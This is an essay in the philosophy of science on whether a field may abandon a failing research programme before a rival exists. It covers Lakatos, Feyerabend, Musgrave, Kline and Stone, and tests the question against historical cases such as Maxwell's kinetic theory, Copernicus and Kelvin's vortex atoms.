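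One of Lakatos's historical cases shows the danger of abandoning a programme too soon. In 1881 the American physicist Albert Michelson announced that his experiment had refuted the hypothesis of a stationary ether, the medium thought to carry light. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated, and that the hypothesis predicted only half the effect he had looked for. Anyone who had dropped the hypothesis because of the 1881 result would have reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, since physicists did eventually give up the ether.

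Some of Popper's followers criticise the advice to wait. Agassi, for example, calls it stupid to "hold on to your faith in a refuted theory until you can replace it". But Lakatos did not ask for faith. He thought that probably every scientific theory ever proposed is false, and that one theory can supersede another even if both have failed tests. A follower of Lakatos could be sure that the smell theory is false and still keep working on it. His rule is therefore easier to defend as a rule about effort than about belief, and he stated it in terms of effort for whole programmes.

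### From theories to programmes

The definition of falsification has a loophole, which Lakatos called the tacking paradox. Any theory T can be combined with an unrelated claim, such as a surprising but correct prediction about a crater on the moon. The combined theory keeps all of T's successes and makes an extra prediction, which observation confirms. It therefore meets the definition for falsifying T, although there may be nothing wrong with T.

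To close the loophole, Lakatos required that the successive theories in a series belong together. The research programme connects them, in particular through its plan for future work, which he called the positive heuristic. Newton started with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them all a size, and finally allowed for the pull of the planets on each other. He must have known that his first models were false, and he knew roughly how he would improve them, so an observation that disagreed with one of them was not a serious setback.

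A programme degenerates when its plan runs out. At one point Lakatos nearly said that scientists should then stop working on it. He wrote that if a programme ceases to anticipate new facts, its hard core "might have to be abandoned".

Some twenty pages later he asked what could be an objective reason for rejecting a programme, and gave a firmer answer. There has to be a rival programme that explains the first one's success and then overtakes it by showing more heuristic power, the power to anticipate new facts. Degeneration alone is not enough, nor is a failed prediction or a Kuhnian crisis. In his example, Niels Bohr's programme for explaining the atom was already degenerating when wave mechanics appeared and replaced it.

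But scientists can tell that a programme is degenerating without comparing it to a rival. They can compare its latest theories with its earlier ones and check whether the latest have predicted anything new that turned out to be true. The seabird laboratory could already do this. Lakatos therefore had a way to judge a programme with no rival, but he did not say that anything should follow from the judgement.

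In a footnote to his account of Bohr, Lakatos briefly considered a degenerating programme with no rival. He suggested that scientists in this position may become unusually sensitive to anomalies and feel that they are in a crisis. He did not say what they should do.

### Rejecting a programme means ceasing to work on it

In another footnote, Lakatos defined "rejection" of a programme as "the decision to cease working on it". This extends the replacement claim to anyone working on any theory, even one that no field ever accepted, such as the smell theory. The laboratory would then have no objective reason to stop until somebody had a better account of how the birds navigate.

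The claim that a programme may not be abandoned before a rival exists is much harder to believe than the claim about falsification. People stop working on a programme because the money has run out, because they have thought of a more important problem, or because they are not good at the work. Lakatos's arguments are about how evidence bears on theories, and they do not show that any of these reasons is a bad one.

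Lakatos wrote that it would be wrong to suppose one must stick with a programme until it has used up all its power, and that one may introduce a rival well before then. His rule makes most sense for a whole field. Individual scientists may leave when they like, but the field should keep the programme going until a rival has beaten it.

The footnote belongs to a passage about protecting young programmes. A new programme may take years to catch up with a powerful rival, and Lakatos said that scientists should not abandon it if it would count as progressive "supposing its rival were not there". Here he judges a programme without comparing it to a rival. The smell programme, which has no rival, fails this test. Lakatos thought that a programme that passes should be protected for some years, but he did not say what should happen to one that fails.

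### No saturation point

Lakatos denied that anyone could know that a programme has nothing more to offer, which rules out one reason for stopping a programme that has no rival. He mentions old, tired programmes near their "natural saturation point", but explains in a footnote that the phrase is ironic and that no such point exists. He had believed in it some years earlier, when he was, in his words, "more of a Hegelian". He now held that nobody can foresee a limit to the theories people will invent, and that even a false theory may bring some success.

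Lakatos could point to the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms. For decades it seemed to lag behind a rival theory that did without atoms. In 1905 it overtook the rival by explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, so anyone who had declared the kinetic theory exhausted in 1900 would have been wrong.

One late success is a good reason to be modest about predicting the end of a programme, but a weak reason to continue one, because it does not show how often persistence succeeds. Any programme might recover, even one that is clearly not worth pursuing, so if the possibility of recovery were enough reason to continue, we could never abandon any programme.

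Lakatos himself gave a reason to consider the talent and money a programme uses. In an appendix he wrote that a brilliant school of scholars, backed by a rich society, might succeed in pushing almost any fantastic programme ahead. If so, a programme's success depends partly on how much talent and money go into it, but his rule doesn't account for what those resources might have achieved elsewhere.

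### Rivals early

Lakatos described Kuhn's normal science as just a research programme that has achieved a monopoly. Unlike Kuhn, he thought such monopolies were rare, never lasted long, and were bad for science: "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress." He saw no reason to wait until a theory is in trouble before looking for a better one, since science would benefit from a better successor to any theory. He wondered what would have happened if Louis de Broglie's paper that began wave mechanics had been published in 1914 instead of 1924.

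The replacement rule does little harm in the kind of science Lakatos wanted. A field with four programmes can keep each one until another has overtaken it, and most of its researchers will still be doing promising work. The rule does much more harm in a field with only one programme, especially if that programme is degenerating. Lakatos said such monopolies were rare, but he gave no count.

Lakatos's advice to look for rivals early is probably the most useful thing he offers the seabird laboratory, which could assign its people to invent another explanation. But the advice conflicts with his own footnote. Someone who spends all her time looking for an alternative to smell, and has not yet found one, has stopped working on smell. In Lakatos's sense, she has rejected the programme before a rival exists. He could allow this for some members of the field, as long as others keep working on smell.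 If everyone joins the search, the field breaks his rule by following his advice.

### Feyerabend: why not wait longer?

In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Feyerabend made the best-known objection to Lakatos. Lakatos gives a theory time to develop and judges it with hindsight. Feyerabend argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be starting a long advance, so Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit.

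If Lakatos sets no time limit, nobody knows when to apply his standards, and they are, in Feyerabend's phrase, a "verbal ornament". If he does set one, Feyerabend asks, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had himself complained that naive falsificationists reject theories that might have recovered, and the same complaint would apply to his time limit.

The objection applies even when a rival is more successful, since Lakatos allowed that a beaten programme can recover with a new version and a confirmed prediction. Still, a successful rival gives scientists an occasion to reconsider, which the seabird laboratory lacks. Each spring its researchers can reasonably say that one more season might make the difference, and Lakatos's 1970 essay contains no rule for when they should stop saying so.

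Feyerabend overstated one half of his case, because a time limit on work need not be a verdict on the truth. The laboratory could decide to study smell for five more years and then do something else, without claiming to have refuted anything. It might stop a year too early, but any decision about how to spend time carries that risk, and stopping too early is not the mistake Lakatos found in naive falsificationism.

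### Lakatos's answer: an honest record

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend and Kuhn in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", first published in 1971. He now conceded that it can be rational to stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but he said a scientist may not deny the programme's poor record. Taking a risk is perfectly rational, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." He wanted the scores of rival programmes to be always on public display, and he accused both critics of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do.

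An honest record is useful because it keeps researchers from continuing because they have deceived themselves about how badly things are going. But it gives the seabird laboratory no reason to stop. Lakatos would not object if the director published a list of every failed prediction and continued for another thirty years.

Lakatos also said how institutions should treat degenerating programmes. People who stick to one, he wrote, can mostly do so only in private. Journal editors should refuse their papers, which will generally contain solemn restatements or repairs after the fact, and "research foundations, too, should refuse money." He accepted that these decisions call for common sense, that people will disagree about them, and that there must be some way to appeal. He also meant his standards for people outside the field, and *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes him comparing them to a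 statute book that can direct a lay jury. A foundation official who knows nothing about birds could still check whether the smell programme had predicted anything new.

Here, for once, Lakatos gave a reason to end a programme that has no competitor. The passage doesn't require a foundation to wait for a rival, so the foundation can stop paying after ten years of failed predictions. The retired member of the group can carry on at home with his old recordings, but nobody can charter a ship in private, so most of the research will end.

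Refusing to fund a programme because it is degenerating does not fit well with Lakatos's 1970 essay. If rejecting a programme means ceasing to work on it, a foundation that refuses the money has in effect brought about the programme's rejection because of degeneration alone, which Lakatos had said was not sufficient. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that scientists may always continue if they can, but nobody has to pay them. The claim that only a better rival eliminates a programme would then hold for what scientists may reasonably try but not for what funders must support, so it would do little to protect programmes in expensive fields.

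Lakatos's argument for refusing publication or funding is also stronger in some circumstances than in others. An editor can fairly reject a paper that only restates an old position, but has less reason to reject a careful report that the birds came home with their nostrils blocked, because other researchers can learn from it. If a foundation withdraws its money and there is no other programme on bird navigation to fund, it must choose between different problems, and Lakatos did not explain how to do that.

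### Musgrave: advice to the community

Alan Musgrave, Lakatos's former student and co-editor, had already pressed him on this point in a letter, asking when loyalty to a programme stops being rational. He returned to the question in *Method or Madness?* (Musgrave, 1976), published in a volume in Lakatos's memory. In the subtitle, he asks whether Lakatos's methodology can be rescued from "epistemological anarchism", Feyerabend's position.

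Lakatos and the philosopher John Worrall held that a methodology only appraises theories and does not tell scientists what to do. Musgrave argued that it should do both, and proposed addressing the advice to the scientific community instead of the individual scientist. *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (online 2022) examines his argument step by step.

Feyerabend's question, "Why not wait a little longer?", is reasonable for one team to ask, but much less so for an entire field. A community does not need a date by which every scientist must leave a failing programme. It can be glad that one stubborn team is carrying on and still object if all twenty do, because if the programme never recovers, the field will have nothing else to show for its time. Kuhn had defended differences of opinion among scientists on similar grounds, as a way to spread the risk.

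Advice of this kind is easy to give when a rival exists, since most people should move to the programme that is doing better and a few should stay. Without a rival, those who leave must either look for a new idea or turn to another problem. Knowing that a programme is degenerating does not help the community decide how much bird navigation matters compared with, say, the spread of bird flu. But it does suggest that twenty teams are too many for that programme, even if nobody has a better theory.

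So Musgrave's approach can justify shrinking a programme that has no competitor, but it may not be able to justify closing one, because the last remaining team can always say that somebody ought to keep the possibility open. If there was only ever one team, as with our seabirds, advice to the community is the same as advice to the team, and Feyerabend's question is as hard as before.

### Testing the rule against history

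Lakatos wrote in 1971 that scientists are not being rational if they instantly accept an experiment as decisive against a theory when no better theory is available. The historian, he argued, then has to explain their decision by psychology or social conditions. He called such explanations "external history". If the rule covered single hypotheses, Brewster's decision to drop the absorption account of the dark lines in sunlight would presumably need an explanation of this kind.

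Lakatos's view seems similar to Kuhn's suggestion that people who reject a paradigm without a replacement have stopped being scientists, except that Lakatos considers such people irrational. A single example of someone doing this therefore doesn't refute either view.

But Lakatos made his rule more open to historical objections than Kuhn's. He held that philosophers should judge a theory of scientific rationality by the account it gives of the history of science, and he recommended his own partly because it could explain as rational much that other theories had to blame on stubbornness or vanity. For example, he claimed that it explained why scientists keep working on a theory after an experiment has gone against it. If historians found that fields had often dropped failing programmes before a successor appeared, and had good reasons at the time, that would count against him by the same test.

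## Arguments and cases against the claim, 1988 to 1991

By the 1980s most philosophers who wrote about how scientists test theories took the replacement claim for granted. Kline, a philosopher at Iowa State University, called it the received view and was surprised to find hardly any sustained argument for it in print. Hilary Putnam claimed credit for the idea in 1974, and Popper, whose philosophy seems to contradict it, replied that he had thought of it before both Putnam and Kuhn.

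Kline thought the claim was false. In his 1988 paper, he reconstructed the best argument for it, tried to show where that argument fails, and briefly mentioned cases in which scientists rejected a theory without having a replacement. In 1991, Mark Stone argued that Kuhn's most discussed example, the Copernican revolution, was another such case.

### Laudan's comparative principle

Kline took his main example of the received view from Laudan's book *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan held that all evaluation of theories and research traditions, his counterpart to research programmes, must be comparative. He wrote that what matters is how a tradition compares with its competitors, not how effective it is "in some absolute sense". An effective tradition, for Laudan, solves many important problems while creating few new ones. Kline could not find an explicit argument in the book for the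 principle that evaluation must be comparative.

The principle that all evaluation is comparative is not quite the same as the replacement claim. If a field has only one programme, there is nothing to compare it with, so under the principle we cannot judge it good or bad. To conclude that the seabird laboratory should keep studying smell, we would need to add that researchers may abandon a programme only if it has compared badly with a rival.

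In *Scientific Change*, Laudan, Donovan and colleagues (1986) listed what leading writers had claimed about how science changes, using "guiding assumptions" as a neutral term for paradigms, programmes and traditions. They attributed to Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan himself the thesis that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative set is available. That is too strong for Feyerabend, who wrote only, in a 1965 passage that Kline quotes, that troublesome facts by themselves are "almost never" enough to eliminate a theory.

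Comparing theories can mislead even when a rival exists. Mayo (2006) argues this against followers of Popper who say it is reasonable to believe whichever theory best survives serious criticism. That theory may have passed only weak tests, which are little evidence that it is true. Her objection also applies to Laudan's principle. If the smell theory has failed ten tests and the magnetic theory has passed one easy test, the magnetic theory has the better record, but the laboratory's researchers still have little reason to believe it.

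### Rejection without proof

Kuhn had argued that anyone who counts only severe misfits against a theory needs a measure of severity. Kline replied that this argument depends on two assumptions Kuhn barely defended: that scientists need a measure of "degree of falsification" to pick out the severe misfits, and that no such measure can work.

Kline suspected that Kuhn was really relying on the Duhem problem. A failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, so it seems nobody can tell whether an anomaly refutes the theory or only requires a change in the auxiliary assumptions.

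Kline accepted that Duhem had shown that no theory can be refuted conclusively, but denied that rejection has to be conclusive. Scientists could reject a theory once they had shown that the auxiliary assumptions behind the failed prediction were extremely probable. They would need to compare the theory only with the world, so no rival would have to exist. He found no argument in Kuhn or anyone else that rules this out.

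Kline found support in an early paper by Laudan, a 1965 reply to the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. Grünbaum had argued in 1960 that scientists can sometimes establish the auxiliary assumptions well enough to falsify a hypothesis, and gave an example about the geometry of physical space. Laudan replied that the auxiliary assumption in Grünbaum's example was only probable. Giving up the hypothesis might be prudent, he wrote, but "the demands of prudence do not carry logical weight". He also allowed that Grünbaum's experiment might lead a rational person to stop advocating the hypothesis. Kline took this to show that a rational person can reject a hypothesis without proving it false and without having a rival to it.

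A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let t be the probability of the theory before the test, and a the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions are true. Suppose that the two are independent, and that the failed result is equally likely whether the theory, an auxiliary assumption or both are false. After the prediction fails, the probability of the theory is:

t(1 − a) / (1 − ta)

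Suppose the laboratory gives the smell theory a probability of 50% and is 99% sure that the nostril plugs work and that the birds cannot see the coast. If the birds still come home, the probability of the smell theory drops to about 1%. An astronomer who is 99% sure of Newton's theory, and equally sure that no unknown planet is disturbing Mercury, would give Newton's theory about 50% after it failed to predict Mercury's motion. The auxiliary assumptions are equally secure in both cases, but only the laboratory has good reason to reject its theory. This may be part of why Brewster gave up his account of the dark lines in sunlight so soon after one eclipse, while physicists kept Newton's theory for decades.

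The formula does not include a rival, but a defender of Kuhn could say that one is implicit in the assumption about how likely the failed result is. The probability that the birds get home if smell does not guide them depends on what does guide them. Nobody knows what that is, and Kuhn thought that people could not survey all the possibilities.

The objection has some force, but a rough estimate is often enough. These birds come home every year, so if they do not use smell, blocking their nostrils should make little difference. The researchers can predict this without any theory of what the birds use instead. Such an estimate is much less reliable when the result would be surprising whatever the explanation.

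### Returning to a rejected theory, and using one

Kline also tried to explain why so few people had questioned the received view. They may have thought that rejecting a theory means never returning to it, which only a conclusive refutation could justify. But even on Kuhn's account, scientists can reject a theory at one time and accept it at another. Someone who rejects a theory because the evidence makes it improbable can also change her mind when the evidence changes.

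The list by Laudan and colleagues includes two opposite answers to the separate question of how often scientists return to old frameworks. The historian Gerald Holton's answer is that people often revive abandoned guiding assumptions, and the other, attributed to Kuhn, is that they never do. Brewster's absorption idea, a hypothesis rather than a whole framework, returned in Kirchhoff's work.

The received view may also come from the assumption that rejecting a theory means ceasing to use it. In Kuhn's account, a theory that solves problems better replaces the rejected one, so nobody has to work without a theory. Kline answered that people can know a theory is false and still use it where it works. His examples were classical mechanics and the conservation of parity, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for a process and its mirror image. He wrote that physicists have rejected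 both but use them more often than the better theories.

A scientist who stops believing a paradigm can continue working with its methods. This weakens Kuhn's argument that a scientist who drops a paradigm without a replacement has no way to do research. But it also limits Kline's objection, because by "rejection" he means believing that a theory is false and beyond repair. Someone who defends the replacement claim only as a claim about which framework scientists work with could accept nearly everything he says.

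### Dark lines, prisms and gases

Kline's most detailed case is Brewster's absorption account. Brewster had developed it well beyond a guess, and the English astronomer John Herschel shared the basic idea. Brewster held that the sun's original light was continuous across the spectrum and that gases produced by combustion removed the missing rays. He worked out the account's implications for the dispute over whether light is a particle or a wave. He also compared spectra and argued, with flawed reasoning, that the sun's atmosphere contains the same absorbing materials as nitrous acid gas. He gave up the account after Forbes's eclipse observation, although he had no alternative.

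Kline compared this case with that of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who investigated childbed fever and rejected several explanations before he found a better one. Kline conceded that both cases concern only hypotheses, which lie outside Kuhn's claim. The concession is fair, but Kuhn's defenders still have to explain where a hypothesis ends and a theory begins. Brewster's account had guided a good deal of research, so it was not obviously too small to count as a theory.

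For theories, Kline gave two examples, each a short paragraph long. In one, taken from the philosopher Ronald Laymon, Newton refuted what he called the received laws of refraction. Under these laws, a round beam of sunlight should form a round image after passing through a suitably placed prism, but the image was about five times as long as it was wide. Newton considered extra assumptions that might explain the shape. He also showed that improving the measurements, or the assumptions behind the experiment, would not bring the laws closer to the result.

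This is a good way to deal with the Duhem problem. Newton did not have to prove all his auxiliary assumptions true if he could show that any plausible error in them was too small to matter. The seabird laboratory could similarly work out how much air would have to leak past the plugs for a bird to smell its way home.

The prism, however, is no better an example of rejection without a replacement than Brewster's dark lines, and arguably a worse one. Newton published his refutation in 1672 together with his own theory, that sunlight is a mixture of rays which a prism bends by different amounts. He also kept the basic law of refraction and applied it to each colour separately. But his argument that the old laws could not explain the image did not depend on his new theory, and someone who thought the theory absurd could still have accepted the argument. The case therefore supports Kline's point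 about how scientists can argue against a theory, but not the claim that they abandon one theory before they have another.

Kline's other example is James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of heat. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand than if its volume is fixed. The kinetic theory predicts that the ratio between the two amounts is 1 + 2/n if energy spreads equally over the n independent ways a molecule can move. A rigid molecule can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so n is 6 and the ratio should be about 1.33, but for air it is about 1.4.

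Giving molecules moving parts makes the problem worse, because each part adds to n and brings the ratio closer to 1. According to Kline, Maxwell tried more and more complex internal structures, and then tried to prove that no internal mechanism could produce the right ratios. He concluded that the theory was mistaken and beyond repair, and was discouraged because he had no idea what the right account would be.

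The Maxwell case is stronger than the other two. The kinetic theory was a theory by any standard, Maxwell had nothing to replace it with, and he had a reason to think that further repairs of the same kind would fail. If he believed what Kline attributes to him, he had rejected the theory in Kline's sense. But he was one physicist, and he had not abandoned the theory in the sense of ceasing to work on it. He kept publishing on it until 1879, the year he died.

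The field did not abandon the kinetic programme either. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, quotes the philosopher Peter Clark's judgement that the programme degenerated after 1880 and became empirically progressive after 1905, with its success on Brownian motion. Quantum theory later explained the ratios that had troubled Maxwell. Some motions take up almost no energy at ordinary temperatures, so energy does not spread equally over every possible motion.

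Maxwell was therefore right that no mechanism of the kind he considered could save the theory, but the same verdict on the whole programme would have been wrong. The fault lay in the mechanics that physicists applied to the molecules, and the idea that heat is molecular motion survived. An argument that no repair will work covers only the repairs that its assumptions allow, and Maxwell could not have allowed for quantum mechanics. Anyone who wants to close a programme on such grounds should check whether the argument depends on something outside the programme's hard core.

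### Copernicus

In "A Kuhnian Model of Falsifiability" (1991), Stone argued that science sometimes rejects a paradigm when no successor exists, and that this best describes what happened to Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Kuhn himself had come close to saying so when he wrote that astronomers had to recognise that their paradigm was failing before Copernicus's rejection of it "and his search for a new one". If Copernicus rejected the paradigm and then had to look for another, his decision to reject it was not also a decision to accept its successor.

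Stone divided discoveries into spontaneous, implicit and directed ones. He accepted Kuhn's claim for the first two kinds and denied it only for directed discoveries. The names suggest that he did so because people usually look for a new framework when they have already decided that the old one is inadequate, whereas someone who finds one without looking may have had no earlier reason to give up the old one.

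Stone also gave a different account of how such a framework fails, arguing that directed discoveries depend on reductio ad absurdum, in which someone assumes the framework and shows that it leads to an absurdity. The usual account of falsification relies on modus tollens, in which scientists derive a prediction, find that it is wrong, and infer that an assumption behind it is false.

Ptolemy's use of the equant shows how an argument like this might go. Ancient astronomers held that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. To match the observed motion of the planets, Ptolemy had each planet's circle turn at a steady rate only as seen from the equant, a point away from the circle's centre. The principle seemed to require uniform motion about the centre itself, so the equant appeared to violate it. Copernicus complained about this in an early sketch of his system, and wrote that after noticing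 such defects he began to wonder whether there was a more reasonable arrangement.

A contradiction inside a framework avoids part of the Duhem problem, since nobody can blame it on a bad instrument or an unseen planet. It does not show which assumption to give up, but Kuhn held that scientists accept or reject a paradigm as a whole. If he was right, they can reject a paradigm without knowing which part is at fault.

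But the equant alone was not enough to make anyone leave earth-centred astronomy. Astronomers in the Islamic world had objected to it for centuries, and several built systems that did without it and kept the earth at the centre. Copernicus kept uniform circular motion and gave up the stationary earth. By Lakatos's test, he left the earth-centred programme only when he gave up that part of its core, and by then he had at least the outline of a rival. Most other astronomers kept calculating with Ptolemy's methods during Copernicus's lifetime. The case supports Stone if rejecting a framework means judging that it cannot be fixed, but much less clearly if it means no longer using it.

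Lichtenstein's reading, which Fischer reports, is easier to defend because, on that reading, Copernicus judged only that a new framework was more promising than further repairs to the old one. Copernicus and his contemporaries disagreed mainly about which framework would turn out better with more work. He needed to show only that the old astronomy was a poor use of his time, not that it was absurd.

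Stone and Lichtenstein can agree that Copernicus lost confidence in Ptolemy's astronomy before he had a complete replacement. Stone considers this already a rejection, while Lichtenstein considers it a decision about what to pursue. If Lichtenstein is right, the case counts directly against Lakatos's definition of rejection as ceasing to work on a programme, at least for individuals. Copernicus stopped trying to repair the old programme so that he could build its rival. The case is still compatible with the field-wide version of the replacement claim, because the rest of the field kept working with Ptolemy's astronomy.

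### Sixteen case studies

The largest attempt to test such claims against history began at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in the 1980s. Larry Laudan, Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan thought that Kuhn and other historically minded philosophers had used history mainly to illustrate their theories and seldom to test them. According to McAllister, Larry Laudan and his team collected some 250 theses about scientific change, and the three editors then commissioned historians and philosophers to test 32 of them. Their book, *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan and Laudan 1988), contains 16 case studies, ranging from Galileo to plate tectonics.

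Abandonment came into these tests mainly through the question of how scientists react when their guiding assumptions run into empirical difficulties. The theses under test gave six answers:

- Scientists blame their own skill rather than the assumptions.
- They are prepared to leave the difficulties unresolved for years.
- They often refuse to change the assumptions.
- They ignore the difficulties as long as the assumptions keep predicting new phenomena successfully.
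- They regard difficulties as grounds for rejection only if these persistently resist solution.
- They often save the assumptions with hypotheses that nobody can test.

Three case studies in Donovan and Laudan's volume have this question in their titles. They cover Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether, the vortex theory of planetary motion between 1687 and 1713, and theories of fermentation.

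The editors concluded that the evidence supported some of the historical school's claims, such as the importance of large sets of guiding assumptions in the physical sciences. They thought other claims had no foundation, including the special importance of novel predictions and the "alleged insignificance of anomalies". Their conclusion about anomalies goes against Kuhn and Lakatos, who both said that scientists can tolerate anomalies for a long time.

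It does not settle the replacement claim, however. None of the six answers mentions a rival, and scientists could take anomalies very seriously but still wait for an alternative before they leave. The vortex theory case could hardly have tested the claim. It starts in 1687, the year Newton published his theory of gravitation, so a rival was available throughout.

Critics also objected to testing the theses with case studies. McAllister argues that nearly all the 32 theses are claims about correlations between quantities, which a few detailed cases cannot test. He points out that researchers can compare many historical cases without controlling them, in reply to the editors, who had dismissed experiments because nobody can control past events. He also thinks the editors confused two uses of case studies, suggesting hypotheses and testing them, and that a close look at one episode is better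 for suggesting them.

This criticism has less force against the replacement claim than against most of the theses. McAllister allows that a single case can refute the claim that one thing is necessary for another, and Kline defined the replacement claim as a claim of that kind. One clear case of scientists rejecting a framework without accepting an alternative would therefore be enough to refute it.

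Clear exceptions are hard to find, though. Hull, in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, observed that case studies can refute a general thesis in principle but rarely in practice, because people can raise too many objections to their relevance or to how the historian constructed them. The examples from Kline and Stone support his point. A defender can say that Brewster had only a hypothesis, that Newton already had another theory, that Maxwell kept working on his, and that Copernicus was one astronomer among many. Each reply is reasonable, but a claim that needs a different reply for every case starts to look like the degenerating programmes Lakatos criticised.

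Hull preferred systematic studies that use crude but workable measures, and C. E. Perrin, a contributor to the 1988 volume, had done a similar study. According to McAllister, Perrin looked at 69 chemists in eighteenth-century France, and his results went against the thesis that younger scientists are the first to change frameworks. He recorded each chemist's age in 1785 and his age when he first showed in writing that he had adopted the main parts of Lavoisier's oxygen theory.

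A study like Perrin's could test the replacement claim directly if historians also recorded when each chemist last defended phlogiston. The date on which a chemist adopted the new theory cannot by itself show whether he had first spent some years without a theory of combustion. Even with both dates, the study would cover only a field that did find a successor. To find out how often fields give up a framework without a successor, historians would have to start from frameworks in trouble and follow them all, including those that most histories of science leave out because nothing famous came next.

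The selection of cases for the 1988 volume has a similar weakness. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, questions the editors' decision to concentrate on the physical sciences and notes that they took as a premise that "all theory appraisal is comparative". According to Kline, Laudan had asserted the same principle without argument in 1977. A project based on this premise would have had difficulty noticing any cases in which scientists rejected a theory without comparing it to a rival.

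Kindi argues in *The Kuhnian Strawman* that critics who offer historical counterexamples to Kuhn misread his model as an empirical one and attack a stereotype of it. That may be a fair defence of some of his ideas, but Kuhn wrote that his generalisation about when scientists reject paradigms was in part "simply a statement of historical fact", so historical evidence can count against it.

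## Whole programmes that ended without a successor

Most of Kline and Stone's cases are too small to test the replacement claim, or concern one scientist rather than a field. Three larger cases come closer to testing it: the theory that atoms are rings of whirling fluid, the last two years of Niels Bohr's programme for explaining the atom, and the search for a few genes that cause depression. They were chosen because they look like exceptions at first sight, so they can show whether exceptions exist but not how common they are.

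Critics and defenders of the claim can both bend a case to suit them, so it helps to settle the questions before looking at the history:

1. Was it a programme or only a hypothesis?
2. Did people stop working on it, or only stop believing it?
3. Was a rival available at that date? A framework that appeared five years later cannot be what people left for.
4. Did the field keep the problem, shelve it or drop it? A field that no longer asks a question does not need a new answer to it.

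The clearest exception would be a programme that a field's researchers stopped believing in and working on when no rival existed and they still wanted the problem solved.

### Vortex atoms

In January 1867 the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed smoke rings to William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin. Within a month Kelvin told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that atoms might be rings of this kind in a frictionless fluid that fills all space. Kragh's *The Vortex Atom* (2002) follows the theory from that lecture until about 1898, when the last attempt to develop it appeared.

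Kelvin relied on a theorem that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858. Picture a thin tube of spinning fluid. If the fluid has no friction, the tube must either close on itself to form a ring or end at the fluid's boundary, and nothing can create or destroy it. Let σ be the area of its cross-section and ω the speed at which the fluid in it spins. Then

σω = constant,

both along the tube and over time, so if the tube stretches and gets thinner, the fluid spins faster. Two rings linked like a chain can never come apart. Smoke rings fade because air has friction, but a ring in a perfect fluid would last for ever, as atoms seemed to.

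The theory gave the fluid only inertia, constant density and perfect mobility, and everything else was supposed to follow from the laws of motion. Each element would be a different knot or link that vibrated in its own way and so gave off its own colours of light. Kelvin suggested that sodium, which has a double yellow line in its spectrum, might be a pair of linked rings. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because its supporters could not invent a new force whenever they needed one. Kragh estimates that about twenty-five scientists, almost all of them British, contributed to it or argued for it.

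J. J. Thomson developed the vortex theory of the atom furthest, in a prize essay of 1882. He analysed what happens when vortices spaced evenly round a circle are slightly disturbed. The disturbance changes over time as e^(pt), so the vortices only wobble if p is imaginary, but the arrangement breaks up if p is real and the disturbance grows. Thomson found that up to six vortices were stable and that seven were not. If each vortex ring in an atom lets it hold one other atom, no atom in a gas could hold more than six. Chemists knew of no gas that broke this limit, and tungsten chloride, with six chlorine atoms, reached it. But Thomson had to treat nitrogen as able to hold only one atom, although it holds three in ammonia.

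Nobody could calculate most of what the theory had to explain. Tait thought that a full account of two rings colliding might take the best mathematicians in Europe two or three generations. He also said that physicists would have to reject the theory at once if someone showed that it could not explain gravity, but nobody managed to show whether it could. William Hicks, a mathematical physicist in Sheffield, derived an inverse-square attraction between hollow, pulsating rings, but his equations generally implied a second kind of matter that would repel ordinary matter.

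The theory also had difficulty explaining why lead is so heavy if atoms are made of a very thin fluid. Hicks considered rings with denser cores, but admitted that adding a second basic material made the theory less simple. He had also given up part of the theory's hard core, the idea that every atom is only a motion in one uniform fluid.

The theory's predictions were often wrong when they could be tested. A vortex ring with more energy is larger and moves more slowly, so Thomson's theory implied that the particles of a gas slow down as the gas gets hotter. The physicist Osborne Reynolds objected in 1883 that sound cannot travel faster than the particles that carry it. Sound should therefore travel more slowly in a hotter gas, but it travels faster. In 1896 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald calculated that a mercury ring would need about 14 times the radius of a hydrogen ring to account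 for its weight. Volume increases with the cube of the radius, so a mercury atom would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, far more than experiments allowed.

FitzGerald persisted, suggesting that thicker rings, or vortices shaped like spheres or worms, might avoid both problems. But Kragh points out that with this much freedom, the theory could in principle account for the weight of a chlorine atom, and could have done so equally well if chlorine had weighed something else.

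The main supporters left one by one:

- Tait told Kelvin in December 1883 that he was going to "smash" vortex atoms in a lecture, and stopped mentioning them in the middle of the decade.
- Kelvin gave up in about 1887, after years of trying to prove that a ring was stable had convinced him that it was not. He was also dissatisfied that the theory could not explain magnetism or gravity.
- J. J. Thomson had stopped using vortex atoms as a working theory of matter by about 1890.
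- Hicks carried on until 1898.

The date when Kelvin gave up on vortex atoms is a little uncertain. In 1907 he recalled giving up a related idea more than thirty years earlier, but he was still defending vortex atoms in 1884, and the historian David Wilson suggests that he meant twenty years.

Kelvin had stopped both working on the theory and believing it. In a letter that an American physicist printed in 1898, he wrote, "With great regret I abandon the idea that a mere configuration of motion suffices." He added that people might expect to understand the atom one day, so he still wanted the problem solved but did not think anyone had solved it. In the same book, Thomson called a vortex explanation "the goal at which to aim". He had stopped working on the theory because it was too hard to use, but he still hoped that something like it was true. Kragh calls the end of the theory "abandonment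 by exhaustion". No experiment clearly refuted it, and most of its supporters lost interest because it repeatedly failed to produce the results they had been led to expect.

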